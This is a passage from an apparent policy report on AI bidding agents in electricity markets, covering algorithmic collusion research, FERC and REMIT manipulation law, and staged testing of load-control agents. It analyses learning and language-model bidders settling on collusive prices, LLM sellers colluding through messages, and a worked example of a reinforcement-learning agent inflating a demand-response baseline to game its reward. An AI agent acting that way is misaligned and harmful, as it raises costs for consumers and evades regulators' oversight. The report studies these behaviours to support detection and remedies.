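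Limits also let operators make decisions when they have time to think. In one design that Koster and colleagues sketch, the operator adopts a set of plans hours ahead, and the software keeps testing them against new forecasts and alerts the operator when conditions exceed what the plans can handle. If a fleet's load can change by 2 MW a minute and the operator needs ten minutes to understand the problem, the load could move by 20 MW before the operator makes a decision. The software must therefore either alert the operator while there is still at least 20 MW of margin or hold the load steady while it waits.

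## Whether bidding software learns to keep prices high

An operator who reviews an agent's instructions can spot an overloaded line but can't tell from a price alone that it is too high. A program that bids into a wholesale market can respect every operating limit, deliver every megawatt it sold and still cost customers money if it and its competitors' programs have learned to bid above competitive levels. Learning programs reach such prices in many simulations. Economists disagree about why, and there is much less evidence from real electricity markets.

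### How offers set the price

In a typical wholesale auction, each seller offers quantities of power at stated prices. The seller may be the owner of a power plant or battery, or an aggregator offering demand response. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has met demand, and the last offer accepted sets the price paid to every accepted seller. If the operator needs 100 MW and has offers of 60 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and 60 MW at $35 per MWh, both sellers receive $35 per MWh.

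AEMC's *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a staff paper from the commission that writes Australia's electricity market rules, explains why this design encourages sellers to offer at cost. The $20 seller already receives $35, so a higher offer would gain it nothing and risk losing the sale. The argument fails if a seller can predict or influence what its competitors will offer.

Congestion makes it easier for bidding software to keep prices high. Once the lines into an area are full, only local sellers can meet any further demand there, and the area gets its own price. A market with hundreds of sellers can shrink to two or three for a few hours.

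### Two sellers behind a full line

Suppose an area needs 500 MW. Cheap imports supply 300 MW and fill the transmission lines, so local sellers must provide the other 200 MW. Two local sellers each have 250 MW of capacity and costs of $30 per MWh. Either could supply the whole 200 MW, so if one bids above $30, the other can take all its business by bidding slightly less, and this competition brings the price to $30.

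If both offer at $100 and share the 200 MW, each earns $70 on 100 MW, or $7,000 an hour. A seller that undercuts to $99 earns $69 on 200 MW, or $13,800, but only once. If its competitor then offers at $30 in every later round, the undercutter earns nothing more. Let $\delta$ be the value a seller places on profit in the next round relative to the same profit now. Staying at $100 pays when

$$\frac{7{,}000}{1-\delta} \ge 13{,}800, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \ge 0.49$$

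Auctions are only minutes or an hour apart, so almost any seller is patient enough. It is harder for two sellers that never communicate to settle on $100 and make the threat of $30 credible. If they succeed, the result is tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high through repeated interaction, without any agreement.

A single seller's market power can produce the same price. If the area needs 600 MW, the two local sellers must provide 300 MW, more than either can supply alone. Even if one offers all its 250 MW at $30, the other can sell the last 50 MW at $100 and earn $3,500 instead of nothing. It would do so without any cooperation, even if the auction ran only once.

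AEMC expects contracts to reduce the risk of collusion. If each seller has already sold 80 MW at a fixed price, it earns an extra $70 on only 20 MW, or $1,400, by sharing the market at $100. By undercutting, it earns an extra $69 on 120 MW, or $8,280. The threshold for $\delta$ rises from 0.49 to 0.83, and sellers have much less to gain from high prices.

### How a program learns what to offer

A reinforcement-learning bidder starts without knowing any of this arithmetic. In Q-learning, the simplest common method, it keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run profit from making offer $a$ in situation $s$, such as the last round's prices. After each auction it observes its profit $\pi$ and the new situation $s'$, and updates one entry:

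$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each result moves the estimate. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.95$, an estimate of $100,000 for offering at $100 rises to $106,000 if the round earns $7,000 and the best estimate for the next situation is $140,000. The program usually makes the offer with the highest estimate, but early in training it often tries others at random.

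Emilio Calvano and colleagues used those two settings in a 2020 experiment that started much of the current debate. In a simulated market, two firms each used a program that chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price each firm had set. The market was not for electricity and had no network. The programs did not communicate and were not instructed to collude, but they settled on prices that gave the firms about 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would have earned.

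Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and both prices returned to the old level within a few rounds. The researchers interpreted this response as a learned punishment, much like the threat of $30 in the two-seller example.

### A simulated electricity market with four generators

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, looked for the same behaviour on a power grid. Their simulated market has seven buses and four generators, with 157 MW of capacity to serve a fixed demand of 66, 85 or 96 MW. They tested each demand level with three levels of difference between the generators' costs, with and without limits on the lines, for a total of 18 markets.

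Each generator's program receives its own output, its own profit and the price at every bus, but not its competitors' offers. It sets one number, the slope of an offer curve that starts at the generator's true cost and can rise by up to €4,000 per MWh. The algorithm, multi-agent TD3, trains one neural network to set the slope and others to estimate the resulting profit. Training lasted 100,000 auctions in each market, and the results come from the last 10,000, after random experimentation had ended.

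Prices were modestly above the competitive level and showed no clear pattern in markets without line limits. They were much higher in markets with line limits, especially when demand was high and the generators had similar costs. To distinguish collusion from market power, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou applied three tests to three of the markets with line limits.

| Test | What they did | Sign of collusion | Two low-demand markets | Medium-demand market |
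|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Forced one generator to bid for immediate profit | Competitors cut their offers, reduce its profit, then return | Yes, though one competitor barely reacted in one market | No |
| Short sight | Retrained the programs with little memory and little weight on future profit | Offers fall | Offers stayed high, but the punishment disappeared | Little change |
| Best response | Let generators take turns choosing their most profitable offers | Profits rise at first, then fall below the learned level | Yes | No |

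They concluded that the two low-demand markets were consistent with tacit collusion and that the third showed only market power created by the grid. This fits the two-seller example, in which higher demand lets a seller raise the price alone.

The short-sight test is the weakest of the three. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou expected it to lower prices, but it didn't consistently. They still counted the result as support because the punishment disappeared, but a program with almost no memory can hardly punish something that happened several rounds ago. They acknowledge that the grid contributes to the high prices even in the two low-demand markets.

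They call their results an alarm bell rather than conclusive evidence. They picked the three markets as the most suspicious of the 18, so the two-out-of-three result can't be used to estimate how common collusion would be. They also adapted their grid from one designed to make strong collusion possible, and kept demand and costs the same between auctions. During training, the networks that estimated profit could use information about the whole market. Real competitors wouldn't have that information unless they shared it, for example through a common software supplier.

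Language-model bidders can start raising prices without thousands of rounds of bidding. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) simulated a local market in which buyers who fail to trade must pay their utility 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. When language models placed all the bids, the price climbed throughout the simulation. The sellers' models inferred from the price history that buyers would pay more, and the buyers' models kept bidding high to avoid the utility's price. Prices rose without any punishment because the buyers resisted so little.

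In a more general trading game, *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that language-model sellers colluded more when they could message each other. They also colluded sooner and at higher levels when pressed to make a profit, and less under regulatory oversight. The sellers ran on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced.

### Whether the programs collude or just learn badly

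Critics of this research raise practical objections. Calvano's programs needed about a million rounds to settle, which is about 114 years of hourly auctions or nearly ten years of five-minute ones. Most of the experiments use Q-learning, but *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence firms widely use it to set prices. Many of the simulated markets also have only two sellers.

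The deeper objection is that prices may stay high because the programs have not learned that undercutting is profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in Calvano's market and then switched learning off. Prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. In nearly every pair, a forced price cut produced the familiar pattern of prices dropping and then returning.

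But a forced price increase produced the same drop in 960 of the pairs. In 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same pattern of prices from any starting point, so their return after a price cut doesn't show that they were enforcing anything. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best response to each program's fixed strategy. The standard one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best response, which the programs never found, raised profit by an average of 17.5%.

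When researchers matched each program with one from a different training run, the rise in price above the competitive level shrank by 80%. The programs had learned habits that worked mainly with their own training partners. If that holds for commercial software, two companies that trained their bidders separately would have little reason to fear a regulator until the programs had adapted to each other.

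Battery simulations have raised the same doubt. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) had separate learning programs run simulated batteries and obtained outcomes that looked collusive. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin attributed these outcomes to imperfect exploration, meaning the programs had tried too few alternatives. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) showed that Q-learning programs with no memory of past prices should eventually reach competitive prices if they keep experimenting, though this can take an extremely long time.

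There are good replies to the practical objections. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) used a newer algorithm in the same kind of two-firm market and got high prices within about 50,000 rounds, which is nearly six years of hourly auctions but only about six months of five-minute ones. In 36% of cases, learned punishments made a one-round deviation unprofitable. This only partly answers Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, because the profitable deviations in their experiment were better planned than a one-round price cut.

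*Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning can lock in high prices with any number of sellers, under certain conditions. Two sellers is also a realistic number for a congested area. A real market is harder to learn than these simulations because demand, weather and fuel costs keep changing, but a company could avoid some of the slow and costly learning by training its program in a simulator first.

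The deeper objection is probably right about many of the Q-learning results, but customers pay the same price whether programs punish undercutting or never learn to undercut. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Better exploration should lower prices that are high because of poor learning. If programs do punish undercutting, better learning could make the problem worse, and a regulator would do more good by limiting what competitors can see of each other's offers.

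### Shared bidding software in Australia

Australia has some of the best field evidence because its National Electricity Market publishes detailed bids. Sellers divide their capacity among up to ten price bands. They set the band prices the day before but can move quantities between bands until shortly before each five-minute auction. Automated systems now make the vast majority of these changes for batteries and renewable plants, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026).

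The regulator defines automated bidding as software that follows predefined instructions or rules. AEMC describes one leading product, Fluence's Mosaic, as using machine learning to forecast prices and then calculating the best bids from the forecast. These systems don't necessarily learn by trial and error, as a Q-learning program does when it discovers a strategy from its own profits.

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) examined whether competitors that use the same bidding software still compete. The data cover 52 large batteries from April 2025 to February 2026. Public sources linked 42 of them to a software provider, and two products, Tesla's Autobidder and Mosaic, ran about two-thirds of that capacity.

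Batteries in the same region with the same provider tended to change their bids at the same times. Their average correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.35 after July 2025, when the market operator began publishing more about how much energy batteries held. For batteries in the same region with different providers, it stayed below 0.05. Similar timing doesn't prove collusion, because two batteries that use the same forecast will react together even if each bids only for its own owner.

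To test for more than that, Eschenbaum looked for sales that batteries had passed up. The method estimates what each battery's stored energy would be worth later in the day, moves some of its capacity from just above the market price down to that price, and recalculates the auction. If the owner would have earned more, the original bid is hard to explain as the owner's best choice. It may make sense if the software also gives weight $\lambda$ to the profits of other owners that use it:

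$$\Delta\Pi_{\text{owner}} + \lambda\,\Delta\Pi_{\text{others, same software}} \le 0$$

Suppose selling another 10 MW would earn the owner $200 but lower the price, costing the other users $250. Passing up the sale makes sense only if $\lambda$ is at least 0.8. A battery that bids only for its owner has a $\lambda$ of zero.

Eschenbaum ran the test on evening peaks, using 15,882 cases in which a battery had capacity to move. When one provider operated roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity priced near the market price, the estimate of $\lambda$ was at least 0.75 and mostly 1. There was no sign of the effect below 30%, and above 70% there were too few cases with several owners to tell.

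The best evidence that the software matters is a comparison of the real groups of batteries with 500 made-up groups that had the same number of members and the same capacity but used different providers. None of the made-up groups explained the missed sales as well as the real ones did. The effect was strongest in bids from the last 15 minutes before dispatch, when forecasts are accurate, so hindsight is unlikely to explain it.

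Private costs are harder to rule out, especially for Mosaic. For Mosaic, an unmeasured cost of $8 to $28 per MWh, depending on the provider's market share, would explain the missed sales just as well as shared profits do. Eschenbaum's estimates of the value of stored energy can vary by $11, which is close to the lower end of that range. Explaining the Tesla results would take a cost of at least $16, and in two of the four ranges of market share no fixed cost per MWh would be enough. Even with $\lambda$ at its best value, most of the unexplained restraint remains.

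The industry disputes that software makes these decisions. In its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026), Fluence told the regulator in April that automated systems carry out strategies set by the companies that use them, and that when a trader changes settings, this often triggers a new bid. Neoen, a battery owner, likewise said in its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) that many bids combine automated and human input. Eschenbaum assumes that owners rarely override the software. But if traders at separate companies made the decisions, it would be hard to explain why the effect varies with the choice of software.

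Competition between software vendors might limit the problem. WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms* notes that new vendors can enter this market fairly easily, and an owner whose software passes up profitable sales has a reason to switch vendors. But the owner may not notice the missed sales, since finding them required reconstructing the whole auction.

Eschenbaum estimates the cost to consumers at about A$5.5 million a year, tiny in a market that trades well over A$10 billion of electricity. The estimate covers one battery at a time and would grow as more batteries connect. Batteries have also brought benefits. According to Energy-Storage.news' *‘One market into many’*, the regulator's 2026 market performance report found that wholesale prices fell at all times of day in 2025, though evening prices stayed above their pre-2022 level. RenewEconomy's *Significant shift* says new batteries and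 more diverse ownership have increased competition. But counting owners would miss the concentration Eschenbaum found, because 83% of the profit protected by the missed sales belonged to other companies.

### Why high battery prices in Texas prove little

Batteries supplied only about 1% of the power on the main Texas grid in 2025 but set the price 23% of the time, according to Energy Risk's *Ercot reforms ace winter but Iran conflict and summer pose bigger test*. On Energy's *ERCOT's battery brawl* reports that prices averaged $56 per MWh in those hours, $21 more than when gas plants set the price.

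That difference can arise without collusion because a battery that sells energy now can't sell it later. Suppose a gas plant's costs are $35 at four o'clock and a battery's owner expects a price of $90 at seven. The owner expects to earn less by selling at four for under $90 than by waiting. If the operator needs the battery at four, the price will be $90 even without market power or collusion. Brattle Group (2026) has warned PJM that rules on offers can wrongly suppress this opportunity cost.

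The same fact can make inflated offers hard to detect. If two batteries' programs had learned to offer power at $120 in that situation, only $30 of the price would come from reduced competition. A regulator would need a good estimate of what the owners expected at seven o'clock to separate that $30 from the rest.

Scarcity can push prices much higher than that. On the very cold morning of 20 February 2025, Texas set a winter record for net load, the demand left after wind and solar power. The Dallas Fed reports that day-ahead prices had exceeded $800 per MWh and that batteries responded by charging overnight at more than $100 per MWh and supplying up to 4,500 MW at the peak. An alarm set at $500 would have gone off that morning even though the batteries were doing what the grid needed.

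Low average prices don't rule out collusion either. The independent market monitor's *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* (McDonald, 2026) found a surplus of supply. Electricity costs rose by 13.8% in 2025 while the price of gas rose by 61%, and the extra payments triggered by shortages were the lowest since they began. But two sellers behind a full transmission line could still charge $100 for a few hours without much effect on the yearly average. The overview doesn't test whether batteries' offers matched their opportunity costs.

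A Texas version of Eschenbaum's test would need each battery's offers, its stored energy, the name of its software provider, and a program that could recalculate the auction. Some bidding data is public, but only after a delay. When prices for reserve power briefly jumped after a redesign of the Texas market in December 2025, Canary Media's *Texas’ energy market redesign could leave battery developers in limbo* noted that details of the winning bids would not appear for 60 days. By then, a program bidding every five minutes would have taken part in more than 17,000 further auctions.

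## Whether manipulation law covers strategies that no person intended

Even with every bid and meter reading, a regulator has to show that somebody broke a rule. In American wholesale electricity markets, the main rule against manipulation bans fraud, which requires a guilty state of mind. But a learning program can arrive at a dishonest trader's strategy without anyone at the company thinking of it. Other rules don't depend on state of mind, but each covers only some of the strategies a program might find.

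### What FERC has to prove

Section 1c.2 of FERC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2006) bars any entity from using a scheme to defraud, misleading others about a material fact, or following a practice that "operates or would operate as a fraud" in connection with electricity sales that FERC regulates. To prove a violation, FERC must show fraudulent conduct, a guilty state of mind (scienter) and a connection to a market under its authority.

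FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), against a paper mill, interprets "fraud" broadly to include any action taken for the purpose of "impairing, obstructing or defeating a well-functioning market". A company can commit fraud without breaking any of the market's rules.

The connection to FERC's jurisdiction is easy to prove when a load sells demand response into a wholesale market, because the Supreme Court upheld FERC's authority over such sales in 2016. A local utility's programme for its own customers may fall outside that authority.

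The difficult requirement is scienter, which means acting intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. FERC (2006) modelled its anti-manipulation rule on Rule 10b-5, the main American ban on securities fraud, and said nobody could violate it without scienter. In securities cases, recklessness usually means an extreme departure from ordinary care despite a danger that was known or too obvious to miss, so ordinary carelessness doesn't qualify.

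FERC can't fine a program, so it has to ask what people at the company knew or recklessly ignored. An engineer does not intend fraud merely by telling a program to maximise profit.

Evans argues in *Regulating Electricity-Market Manipulation* that the focus on fraud leaves out other ways of manipulating electricity markets and forces FERC to stretch its rule to cover them. An earlier FERC rule would have suited learned strategies better because it covered conduct that had no legitimate business purpose and could foreseeably manipulate prices. FERC's *Conditions for Public Utility Market-Based Rate Authorization Holders* (2006), which rescinded that earlier rule, lists specific acts the rule had banned, including creating artificial congestion and colluding to manipulate the market.

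### Two paper mills and a bank

In 2007 ISO New England, the region's grid operator, paid customers for using less electricity than their baseline. It first set the baseline from five business days of meter readings, then updated it daily, except on days when it had accepted the customer's offer to cut load.

Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, normally ran its own generator to meet part of its 20 MW demand. During the programme's hours on the five days that set its baseline, it turned the generator down by about 3 MW and spent about $10,000 on grid power instead. When it returned the generator to normal output, the mill appeared to have cut its demand by 3 MW. It offered cuts at $50 per MWh, the lowest price allowed, so nearly every offer was accepted, which kept the baseline from updating much. Over about six months it received $379,016, roughly 38 times what it had spent.

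Lincoln argued that nobody had explained how to account for its own generator when setting a baseline, and that the rules didn't prohibit what it did. FERC answered that the mill had no reason to buy the more expensive power except to inflate the baseline. Lincoln had also checked twice that accepted offers would freeze the baseline. Because FERC found that Lincoln acted intentionally, it didn't decide whether recklessness would have been enough, so the case gives little guidance on software whose owner didn't know what the software was doing.

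Rumford Paper, another Maine mill, followed a similar plan devised by the consultant Richard Silkman and his firm, Competitive Energy Services. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), Rumford expected to spend $120,000 on extra power and received $2.84 million. Its managers repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and the consultants assured them it was. A company that relies on a vendor's assurances about bidding software could be in the same position.

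JPMorgan's energy unit exploited make-whole payments, which cover the difference when a grid operator schedules a power plant and the market price doesn't cover its bid. The bank controlled old gas plants in southern California with costs of about $45 per MWh, while day-ahead prices averaged $30 to $35. For one plant's minimum output of 91 MW, it bid about $90, twice the estimated cost and the most the rules allowed. For any output above that, it bid −$30, which meant it would pay the operator to take the power. If the plant could produce another 130 MW, its average bid was

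$$\frac{91 \times 90 + 130 \times (-30)}{221} \approx \$19 \text{ per MWh}$$

The California ISO's software therefore scheduled the plant as if it were cheap. In the real-time market, JPMorgan bid slightly above the going price, so the ISO often reduced the plant to its minimum output. The bank then received its full $90 for that output, plus some market revenue for the same energy. Over about seven months, two plants lost $7.6 million at market prices but made $27 million with make-whole payments included.

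That was one of 12 strategies described in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) for JPMorgan, ten of which began while FERC was investigating. FERC's staff determined that the bank tested bids, watched how the market software responded and could then usually predict what it would be paid. Reinforcement learning works in much the same way, but it doesn't produce documents like the presentation in which JPMorgan staff told executives that the make-whole revenue came from a "new asset optimization strategy".

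| Party | Gain FERC sought to recover | Penalty first set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | $379,016 | $5 million | Both sums became claims in its bankruptcy in 2016; final payment then unknown |
| Rumford | $2.84 million | $10 million | Agreed to pay $3.04 million in all in 2013, because of bankruptcy |
| Silkman and his firm | $166,841 | $8.75 million | Agreed to pay $1.475 million in all in 2020 |
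| JPMorgan | $125 million | $285 million | Agreed to pay both sums in 2013 |

All of them settled without admitting a violation. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) records that Lincoln refused to pay and FERC had to sue. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) gives the original penalties for Silkman and his firm, which together were almost seven times the penalties they finally agreed to pay.

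FERC still pursues companies it thinks sold reductions that never happened. In April 2026 it ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million, plus interest. According to FERC, they had collected payments for an energy-efficiency project that didn't reduce energy use.

### How a program could learn to inflate a baseline

Suppose a programme pays $500 for each MWh by which a customer's use falls below its average over the previous ten ordinary days. Electricity costs $40 per MWh. A customer that uses 1 extra MWh on each of the ten days spends $400 and raises its baseline by 1 MWh. When the operator calls for a cut, the customer simply returns to normal and gains

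$$500 - 10 \times 40 = \$100$$

If the baseline excludes event days, a second event the next day brings in another $500 at no further cost, for a total gain of $600. The customer can also profit without predicting events if it uses the extra MWh every ordinary day and events come more often than once every 12.5 ordinary days.

Now suppose an aggregator trains a program to control the load, with a daily reward of

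$$r_t = p\,e_t \max(0,\, B_t - M_t) - c\,M_t$$

where $p$ is the $500 payment, $B_t$ the baseline, $M_t$ the metered use and $c$ the $40 cost of electricity, and $e_t$ is 1 on event days and 0 otherwise. A separate rule ensures that the customer gets all the power it needs. Nothing in the reward mentions inflating the baseline. But as the program experiments, it will sometimes use more than the customer needs, and later events will then pay more. If its inputs include recent consumption, it can learn the connection and repeat the pattern.

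Whether it does so depends partly on how much weight it gives to later rewards. If it values money at $\delta$ times as much for each day it has to wait, ten days of extra use followed by one event are worth

$$500\,\delta^{10} - 40\,(1 + \delta + \dots + \delta^{9})$$

With $\delta$ at 0.95 this is a loss of about $22, but at 0.99 it is a gain of about $70. An engineer who raised $\delta$ so the program could plan further ahead might therefore make baseline inflation profitable without realising it.

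Wang and Tang (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs*, modelled a customer that maximises its payoff and found that it used too much electricity on ordinary days and too little on event days. They calculated this strategy from a model of the programme rather than training software by trial and error, so their result shows that the incentive exists but not how easily a learning agent would find the strategy.

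High electricity use before a demand-response event doesn't prove manipulation. A cold store that chills its rooms further on hot days may be protecting its food, but the extra cooling also raises its baseline. FERC would have to determine which of these was the motive, even though the program pays the same for both.

FERC's case against the aggregator would probably get stronger over time. On the first day, the company's staff might not know what the program will do. After several months, they could see from payment records that ordinary-day use had risen and event-day use had not fallen below its old level, so letting the program continue would look like a knowing choice. If nobody read the records, FERC could argue that the company was reckless, because FERC has publicly penalised baseline inflation since 2013. The rule is weakest against a new strategy that staff neither foresaw nor noticed.

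### Accurate information and limits on offers

Another FERC rule, section 35.41(b), requires certain sellers to provide accurate information to FERC, grid operators and market monitors. FERC doesn't have to prove intent, but a seller has a defence if it exercised "due diligence" to prevent the error. Mondaq's *Avoiding the Al Capone Trap* says such claims appear much simpler to establish than fraud.

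A 2023 case under the rule involved two AES companies that had registered maximum outputs that several of their California power units consistently failed to reach. FERC's staff cited evidence that AES "knew or should have known" some units couldn't reach them. Without admitting a violation, AES agreed to pay a penalty of $3.03 million and return $2.97 million. For a bidding program that learned its strategy, due diligence would presumably include testing the program and comparing its offers with what the equipment delivers.

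The duty of candor covers only companies with FERC's permission to sell power at market-based rates, as Baker Botts explains. An aggregator that sells only demand response may not need that permission. FERC proposed extending the duty to every entity that communicates with it or a grid operator about matters it regulates, but withdrew the proposal in November 2025 (*Duty of Candor*, 2025). The duty is also poorly suited to policing high prices, because an offer to sell at $100 isn't a false statement.

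Individual markets can add their own duties. California requires bidders to have a reasonable expectation that they can deliver what they offer. JD Supra's *FERC Approves Enforcement's Settlements* describes 2023 settlements with two demand-response companies, Leapfrog and OhmConnect, over that requirement. An aggregator whose program routinely offered 20 MW from a fleet that could deliver 10 MW might violate the requirement without any scheme to defraud.

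Market operators deal with high offers more directly, through mitigation, which doesn't require anyone to prove why a seller asked for more. Before setting prices, their software tests whether a seller faces enough competition. If the seller doesn't, and its offer is too high, the software replaces the offer with an estimate of the seller's costs, often with a small margin added.

How much this helps against tacit collusion depends on the test. In the earlier bidding example, with two local sellers behind a full line, the area needs both sellers when demand is 600 MW, so under a simple test a $100 offer would be replaced with one near $30. At 500 MW, the area needs only one of them, and both would pass even if they both held out for $100. PJM and California use a stricter test, which checks whether the market could do without three suppliers at once, and both sellers would fail it.

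Mitigation has little effect on the strategies in the enforcement cases because they relied on low offers. Lincoln and Rumford offered at the lowest price allowed, and JPMorgan's −$30 bids were deliberately low. For batteries, the replacement price also has to include the opportunity cost of selling now.

| Rule | State of mind | Inflated baseline | JPMorgan's combined bids | Two sellers holding out for $100 |
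|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation | At least reckless | Yes, with proof | Yes, with proof | Doubtful without deception |
| Accurate information | None, but due diligence is a defence | Possibly, for sellers it covers | Only if they include false information | No |
| Offer mitigation | None | No | Mostly no | Yes, if the test is strict enough |

Antitrust law doesn't fill the gap in the last column, because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US ban on collusion, requires an agreement.

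### European rules for trading algorithms

REMIT, the European Union's law against abuse in wholesale energy markets, defines manipulation partly by its effects. An order can qualify if it is likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, even if nobody intended that. This makes the law easier to apply to a strategy that an AI agent has learned. Lithuania's regulator used REMIT to fine Litgrid for its mistaken sell order.

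A 2024 revision of REMIT added duties for companies that use algorithmic trading. They must notify both their national regulator and ACER, the EU's energy regulation agency, according to *Revised REMIT brings new obligations for market participants* (2024) by VERT, Lithuania's regulator. The notification duty took effect on 7 May 2024. ACER's *Second open letter revised REMIT* interprets it as covering algorithms that need little or no human intervention. A program that only suggests a price for a trader to enter would probably fall outside it.

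Bird & Bird's *Are you ready for REMIT II?* notes that the new article follows the EU's rules for algorithmic trading in financial markets. Those rules require companies to have risk controls and trading limits, test and monitor their systems, and keep records that let a regulator check compliance. Applied to a learned bidder, they would give an investigator evidence that American law doesn't generally require companies to keep. But much of the testing is meant to prevent erroneous orders and disorderly trading, so a bidder that steadily earns too much might pass.

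Exchanges and brokers also have to report suspicious trading. They filed 204 reports in 2025, a significant increase, according to an ACER announcement republished by Mondo Visione. That figure covers all kinds of trading, so it doesn't show how often algorithms were involved. Nord Pool's *REMIT Best Practice Report* (2026) has a new section on erroneous orders, the kind of mistake Kinect made in Finland. Britain has its own version of REMIT, which the energy regulator Ofgem enforces, and the EU's 2024 changes don't automatically apply there.

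### Choosing a remedy

Changing the payment rule usually works faster than punishing the people who exploited it. In February 2008 ISO New England raised its minimum offer from $50 to $121 per MWh within days of proposing the change, so customers could no longer count on low offers to freeze their baselines. The last of the three related penalty cases did not end until November 2020. But a market operator can fix a weakness only after someone discovers it, and JPMorgan's bidding prompted five rule changes in two years. A program that experiments every day could move on to the next weakness sooner than JPMorgan's traders did.

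A better baseline could prevent some manipulation before anyone discovers it. In the earlier example, averaging over 13 ordinary days instead of ten would raise the cost of inflating the baseline to $520, more than one event pays. If two events came close together, the average would have to cover more than 25 ordinary days to have the same effect, and the weather might have changed by then. *Online Learning for Incentive-Based Demand Response* (2023) instead proposes a way to learn baselines that accounts for customers' incentive to distort what the utility learns.

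The operator could instead compare customers with a similar group that it didn't ask to cut power use. One household can hardly affect a group's average, but an aggregator that controls both groups could raise the comparison group's use during an event. The operator would have to choose the comparison group itself, preferably from customers outside the aggregator's control. Large factories often have no comparable group, but a contract that caps their total draw avoids the need for a baseline.

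For strategies that better payment rules don't prevent, lawmakers could make companies liable if they should have known what their software would do. This would give companies a reason to test their software, and it would be fair in cases of baseline inflation, a well-known trick. Liability is harder to justify when no reasonable test would have revealed the strategy. FERC probably can't adopt this standard under its ban on manipulation, because Congress tied that ban to securities law, and the Supreme Court has held that negligence doesn't satisfy the securities provision. Extending the duty of accurate communication to aggregators would be more practical, because that duty already has a due-diligence defence. Even then, regulators may be unable to collect fines, as the two mills' bankruptcies showed.

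Reviewing the reward function would catch the problem in the earlier example, because $B_t$ depends on the program's own past consumption. The company could remove the incentive, with almost no downside, by training the program with a baseline it can't influence. A review would reveal much less about a bidder whose reward is profit, and even less about a language-model agent that bids from written instructions, because such an agent may have no reward function for bidding.

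Records of an agent's training would help a regulator find out what staff saw and when. But if keeping them is optional, companies have a reason not to, because a record of a suspicious test result is evidence that somebody knew about it. A legal duty to keep these records would remove the advantage companies gain by not looking for problems.

Testing in a market simulator is the most promising way to catch a strategy nobody has thought of. A company could run its program once with demand-response payments and once without, then compare how much electricity it used on ordinary days in each run. An extra 1 MWh a day that appears only with the payments would need an explanation. The simulator has to reproduce the payment rules as well as the market price, because JPMorgan's two plants would have seemed to be losing money if only market prices were included.

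## What testing can establish before an agent controls equipment

A simulator can reveal what a bidding program will do to make money before any customer pays for it. Simulators, laboratory equipment and small live trials can similarly reveal how an agent switches load. These tests are good at finding mistakes that an agent makes often, but much worse at showing that it will almost never make a serious one, because a serious mistake may occur only under a combination of weather, faults and bad data that nobody thought to test.

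### Seven stages from paper to live load

Suppose a utility wants an agent to manage the 20 MW of cold-storage load by itself. Stewart and colleagues write that the electric sector has no widespread regulation of AI, so the utility would have to design its own test programme. It should start with cheap tests that can't hurt anyone, and let the agent control equipment only after it passes them.

| Stage | Purpose | Pass condition | Blind spot |
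|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define permitted conditions and hazards | Settle when the agent may act and what must never happen | Every known hazard has a limit, a test and a fallback | Hazards nobody has thought of |
| 2. Replay history | Compare the agent's decisions with past events | It meets its targets on extreme events kept out of its training | The recorded grid doesn't react to the agent |
| 3. Simulate faults and bad data | See how the grid responds when something breaks | The agent stays within its limits or hands over control in every case | Errors in the simulator |
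| 4. Hardware-in-the-loop test | Try the agent with real devices and communication links | It responds correctly despite late messages, restarts and lost links | Few devices and short runs |
| 5. Shadow mode | Test decisions on live data | No harmful proposal in a full summer and winter, and an explanation for every disagreement with operators | Effects of the agent's own actions |
| 6. Small, reversible authority | Measure those effects | Metered load falls and returns as predicted | Problems that appear only at scale |
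| 7. Wider authority | Increase the load under control in steps | The agent meets the standard of evidence set in advance for each step | Rare conditions and slow changes |

The first stage determines what it means to pass the later ones. For the warehouses, the permitted conditions might be an outdoor temperature between −10 and 40 °C, meter readings less than a minute old and no nearby line out of service. Outside those conditions, the agent would have to hand over control to a fixed schedule or a person. The utility should also define failure before the tests begin, because staff who have spent a year on a project will be tempted to call a failure a near miss.

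In a replay, the agent receives old measurements in order, and testers compare its choices with what the grid needed. They should keep whole events out of its training data, such as all of Winter Storm Elliott. If they remove only random hours, the agent can infer what happened from the hours on either side. A language model's general training data may also include accounts of the storm, so testers need to change the dates, places and quantities or invent new storms. A replay also can't show how the agent's actions would have affected the grid. If the agent cuts 20 MW at 17:05, the recorded voltage at 17:10 is the same as if it had done nothing.

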